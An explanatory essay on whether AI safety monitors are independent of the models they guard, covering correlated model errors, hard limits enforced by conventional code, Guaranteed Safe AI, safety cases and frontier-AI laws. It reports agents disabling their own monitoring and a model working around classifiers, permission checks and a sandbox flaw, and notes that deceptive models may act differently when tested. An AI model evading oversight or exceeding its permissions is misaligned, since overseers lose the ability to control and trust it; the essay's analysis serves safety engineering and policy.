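A learned monitor could still deserve considerable credit if its errors were largely independent of the model's. Two studies from 2025 give reason to doubt that they are, because both found more agreement between language models than independence would produce.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that allows for accuracy, because two very good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. In outline:

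similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions (invented figures). With independent errors, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The second model would then catch only 45% of the first model's errors if used to check it, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

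Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, and found that the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the monitor from a competitor would therefore help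 less than expected to make its errors independent, much as the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs were not independent even though separate teams wrote them.

These results do not give a failure rate for Fable's filters. A classifier trained to detect weapons-related requests does a different job from the model it guards, and Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning predicts shared failures only where the same inputs are hard for both. An attack that gets the model to answer could still be easy for the classifier to detect. Testing this requires attacks that got past the model's own training.

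Cunningham and colleagues compared how different filters ranked the same attacks and found that the probe and the small classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did. This explains why the pair worked better together than either did alone. The result does not fit the usual idea of independence well. An aviation assessor would consider the probe very poorly separated, because it reads its data from inside the function it monitors, yet its errors overlapped less with the small classifier's than the two external classifiers' errors did with each other. Physical separation and different errors are evidently separate properties, and a designer may have to trade one for the other.

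The probe works only with the activations of one model, so engineers have to train a new probe whenever they replace that model, and they lose the easy upgrades that F3269 allows. The comparison also leaves out the language models that graded whether each answer was harmful. A dangerous answer that the graders failed to recognise would not have counted as a successful attack, so the published attack success rates are too low if graders and filters miss the same harmful answers.

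Independence also requires that the monitored part cannot affect the monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records rare cases within the company in which Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. These and a few similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. That could still mean up to 100 cases per million completions, and the count includes only those that the monitoring caught.

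An agent with access to a company's computers may be able to edit its monitor, whereas a neural network that steers a drone cannot edit the autopilot's code. Partitioning therefore has to cover the agent's permissions as well as its memory and processor time.

### Limits that conventional code can check

The fit is much better where the danger is an action that ordinary software can measure and block. Spending is the simplest example. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $500. The agent has spent $380 and has placed orders for another $70 that the card has not yet been charged for. It now asks to spend $60. A conventional program checks:

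spent + already committed + new request ≤ limit

The total is $510, so the program refuses. The proof is the same as for the drone. The account starts within its limit, and every purchase the program allows keeps it within that limit. The proof holds for any model, including one that an attacker has taken over.

The program's details need the same care as a trigger distance. Suppose two copies of the agent each request $40 at the same moment. Either request alone would bring the total to $490, but both would bring it to $530. The program must therefore reserve the money for one request before it checks the next. It must also account for later charges, such as a subscription renewal.

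Permissions work in a similar way. If an agent has to read a customer database but never change it, a read-only account can enforce that limit. The bound is exact, the recovery function refuses the write operation, and the check does not depend on why the agent tried to write. The software that enforces the limit still needs its own evidence, because a flaw in that software can let the agent past the limit. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

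Laboratory equipment brings the method back to physical limits. Shortly before it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard for letting Claude operate such equipment directly. Suppose a model controls a heater that must stay below 80°C (the figures are again invented). The heater warms the sample by 2°C per second, and the sensor and relay take 1.5 seconds to respond. The hot plate adds another 4°C after the power goes off, and the thermometer may be wrong by 1°C. The cut-off must then act at:

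80 − (2 × 1.5) − 4 − 1 = 72°C

A thermostat with its own sensor can cut the power without any software from the AI company. The designer must still check whether cutting the power is safe at every stage, since some reactions become dangerous if the cooling or stirring stops too.

Such limits are narrow. The thermostat prevents overheating whatever the model does, but it cannot detect which compound is in the flask, and somebody could make a dangerous one at 60°C. Similarly, an agent can send a fraudulent email from an account it has permission to use. Engineers can give the hard limits full credit for the hazards they are designed to prevent, leaving the learned filters to handle hazards that depend on meaning.

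## Proposals and laws for judging frontier AI by its safeguards

The thermostat that cuts power to a laboratory heater at 72°C gets full credit because the proof that it works does not depend on the AI model controlling the heater. Some researchers want to base the safety case for advanced AI on this kind of protection, using either simple guards or mathematical proofs about what a system can do to the world. American states and the European Union have begun to ask developers to describe their safeguards. Where these rules mention independence, the term refers to the people who check a safeguard, not the safeguard itself.

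### Trusting the model as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should trust a learned component as little as possible. Because nobody fully understands how a large neural network behaves, they propose surrounding it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional software with strong assurance.

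They accept that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, so they distinguish systems with assured guards from systems with unassured guards. By that distinction, the classifiers around Anthropic's Fable are unassured guards. Protection inside the model, such as training it to refuse, is an even weaker guard because it is hard to call it independent of the model it guards against.

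*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) arranges AI systems by how much of the work the AI does. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering, and its designers can check the learned parts from outside. An agent made from a language model and a few instructions is almost entirely learned, so developers tend to put the protection into the model. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that protection to remain imperfect because the model has huge numbers of rare defects.

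They would accept an AI-based checker if its design differs from that of the system it monitors and it is demonstrably more reliable. That condition is hard for language models to meet. Kim and colleagues found that the models' errors overlap even when they come from different companies.

Bloomfield and Rushby also believed that artificial general intelligence was far off, and called the focus on existential risk a distraction. That forecast already looks doubtful, since frontier AI has advanced faster than the British research agency ARIA expected, leading the agency to change its plans. But the argument for outside guards doesn't depend on the forecast, because a more capable model gives designers more reason to keep the guard out of its reach.

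### What Guaranteed Safe AI would prove

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of the riskiest systems to provide a numerical guarantee of safety. It argues that tests alone cannot supply one, because testers may miss a serious failure and a deceptive model may behave differently when it detects a test. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

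The laboratory heater is an easy case, and a chatbot that gives medical advice is a hard one:

| Part | Heater | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Warms by up to 2°C per second; 1.5-second delay; 4°C of residual heat; thermometer wrong by up to 1°C | Human bodies, the user's circumstances, and what the user will do with the answer |
| Safety specification | The sample never exceeds 80°C | The advice harms nobody, with "harm" defined mathematically |
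| What the verifier would prove | With a cut-off at 72°C, no command can take the sample above 80°C | The chance that an answer leads to harm stays below an agreed limit |

In the heater example, the proof is the calculation that set the cut-off. Dalrymple and colleagues include run-time assurance in their scheme. Their example is a self-driving car with a backup system, which has its own smaller specification, and monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

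"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and tools that automatically generate new attacks reach levels 4 and 5. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives a proof short enough for people to read. The paid attacks on Anthropic's filters belong near the bottom of this scale, although the testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts.

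Proving even simple properties of software takes specialists a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work, while a conventional program of a few hundred lines checks the proofs. Nobody then has to trust the AI, for the same reason nobody had to trust Sha's fast sorting program.

### The change of course at ARIA

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

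The programme has since given up part of that plan. Its director, Ammann, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 update, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme also moved £18 million from machine-learning research to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that it would more likely than not have chosen no team for the machine-learning work.

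The programme now aims mainly to have AI write proofs about other software. It has fully funded its open-source tools, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct, putting cybersecurity first. Ammann lists aims and funding but no finished system from the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. The main evidence that formally proved software withstands attack comes from an earlier American military programme, HACMS. It used formally proved components, including the operating-system core seL4, on systems that included a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attack by testers.

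This scales back the earlier goal of proving that an AI system's effects on the world are safe, but it could still strengthen the parts around a frontier model. Some of the new projects concern software that confines AI agents, where a proof of the right property would rule out flaws like the one in Mythos 5.1's sandbox. The programme also plans to certify designs that follow the Simplex architecture.

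### Harm, the world and the eight steps

Nobody has an adequate definition of harm to put in the specification. A program can measure a substitute, such as whether an answer contains a drug dose above the recommended maximum, but a capable system optimising against that substitute may find answers that satisfy it and still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this problem and suggest using several specifications at once, choosing cautious ones, or specifying safety for a whole system instead of each component. For example, a car collision is easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian.

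They also recommend starting with tasks that need only a simple specification, such as a machine that makes DNA but provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would be useful however people end up defining harm. Its guarantee would cover only the pathogens on its list, so somebody would still have to choose those pathogens.

A similar objection to the world model is that people and economies are too complicated to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human behaviour by proving safety for every action in a wide set, without predicting which one a person will choose. A braking monitor that always assumes a wet road works the same way, and both approaches have the drawback of blocking many harmless actions.

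They reply more generally that an AI able to threaten humanity must plan reliably, so an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This reply is weak because it suggests that useful predictions could exist inside an AI, but not that people could inspect them. A badly designed system can also do great harm without predicting anything well. Their better reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, so others can challenge them.

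A proof is still only as good as those assumptions. If a technician swaps the heater's flask for a smaller one that warms by 3°C per second, the worst case rises to 81.5°C. The proof contains no mistake, but it no longer describes the laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least:

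(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 1,000, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Reducing ε to 1 in 100,000 raises it to 99%. For an agent that takes thousands of actions, the quality of the world model may therefore matter far more than the quality of the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make the most damaging criticism. They divide the assurance of a critical system into eight steps:

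| Step | Covered by Guaranteed Safe AI? |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Yes |
| 2. State what the system must do | No |
| 3. Look for hazards | No |
| 4. Write the safety requirements | Yes |
| 5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard | No |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | No |
| 7. Verify the design and implementation | Yes |
| 8. Write the safety case | No |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures of verification have caused no accidents in modern aircraft, even though engineers verify mostly by reviewing and testing code. Accidents have come instead from requirements that missed a hazard. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not properly address the danger that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down. A stronger verifier would only have shown that the software met those requirements,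 not that the requirements were adequate.

That record comes from conventional software, which engineers understand well. Learned functions are hard to verify, as Bloomfield and Rushby agree, so Guaranteed Safe AI at least addresses a problem that aviation's methods cannot solve. But somebody still has to find the hazards, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft because the developer does not know where customers will use the model.

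A different complaint is that AI developers borrow the language of safety engineering without its substance. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established methods with vague terms and techniques. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a type of safety integrity level, like the ASILs in ISO 26262. The names are similar, but an AI Safety Level classifies a model by what it can do, whereas an ASIL depends on a particular hazard.

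The complaint applies less to the rest of the proposal, which asks for explicit limits on risk and evidence that a system meets them. It applies more strongly to a company that publishes a "safety case" without stating what level of risk is acceptable.

### Where a safety case puts the credit

Safety cases for frontier models differ greatly in how much they rely on safeguards. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (2024), which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to write, argues that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence is that the model fails test tasks that represent parts of an attack. This argument doesn't rely on safeguards at all, so it no longer holds once a model passes the tests. Anthropic could hardly use it for Mythos 5.2, which the company restricts because of the model's capabilities.

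*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts with a model that could help a criminal. Testers attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses that estimate to calculate how much the model would raise the risk of harm. Judging safeguards by the time and effort an attacker needs suits filters better than claiming that nobody can beat them.

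*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, comes closest to run-time assurance. It concerns a hypothetical agent inside an AI company that might leak confidential data. A team of testers builds a version of the agent that leaks as much as it can and runs it against the company's monitors, so the safety case does not assume that the agent would avoid leaking data.

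The safety case still relies partly on limits to the agent's abilities. It works only if the testers' version is at least as good at leaking data as the real agent would be if it tried. The drone's fence proof needs no such condition, because it covers every command the network could send. As models improve, the testers will find it harder to show that they have tried everything the model might.

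### Four sets of rules

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves whether such arguments are good enough. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders find their commitments difficult to verify, according to the *Second key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of work for the International AI Safety Report.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made these frameworks a legal duty. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that the main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it reduces catastrophic risks, reviews whether its measures are adequate, and uses third parties to assess them. The law does not set a minimum amount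 of outside testing or require specific safeguards.

The law's framework rules come closest to requiring independence when they require a company's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. A company could still use the same model as the monitor and comply, provided that its framework described how it managed that risk.

SB 53 also defines a catastrophe but sets no limit on how likely one may be. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An aviation authority would assign a probability and an assurance level to an outcome that severe. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency.

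New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A 2026 amendment gave it California's revenue threshold and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California also caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the main duties. New York goes further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The office can also make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

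Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from this requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audits as compliance audits.

In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to be independent of the developer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

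These are sensible protections against an auditor who favors the developer, but the audit checks compliance. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a classifier on every conversation, and the auditor confirms that the classifier is running. The developer can still pass even if the classifier misses the same dangerous answers that the model failed to recognize when it wrote them. The Senate's version requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework, but it does not require an analysis of how the model and its safeguards might fail together.

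The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security calls for safeguards that hold up under deliberate attack and, with some exceptions, for independent outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. The code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs alongside training the model to refuse, and does not treat a filter as stronger because it is separate from the model.

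### What a certification authority would add

Compared with aviation, the rules look like this:

| | Who checks the safeguards | Technical approval before release | Must a safeguard be independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, which describes its use of third parties | No | No |
| New York | The developer; a state office evaluates large developers | No | No such rule reported |
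| Illinois | The developer; an independent auditor checks compliance | No | No |
| EU code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | No | No |
| Civil aviation | The authority, by methods it has accepted | Yes | Yes, to earn credit |

An aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft, and after certification the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill bars a large developer from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the developer gets one by filing a form and paying a fee. The European Commission's power is closer to grounding a fleet, because it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act. The US government achieved much the same result in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted under trade law, after the models were released, and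 without a published standard that the safeguards had failed to meet.

One difficulty with copying the FAA is that it certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby stress this because software is dangerous only in some setting. A frontier model is used in thousands of settings. An authority could much more easily judge a laboratory that lets a model control its heaters, or a bank that lets an agent make payments, than the model they both use.

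The other difficulty is that an authority needs agreed methods for judging whether a system is safe. Aviation authorities still lack such methods for learned functions at the strictest assurance levels, despite decades of experience with conventional software. An AI authority as cautious as EASA would have to refuse most uses of frontier models in which a failure could kill many people, while a more lenient one would approve models without an agreed way to tell which were safe.

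A smaller step would be to require some independence between a model and its monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby ask policymakers to encourage or require external monitoring, diverse designs, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly for high-risk uses. A rule could require developers to list everything that a model and its monitor share, including training data, company, computer permissions and the model's activations, and to test the monitor on the model's actual failures. California's law already requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body wrote a standard on separating monitors from models, large developers would have to explain publicly how they apply it.
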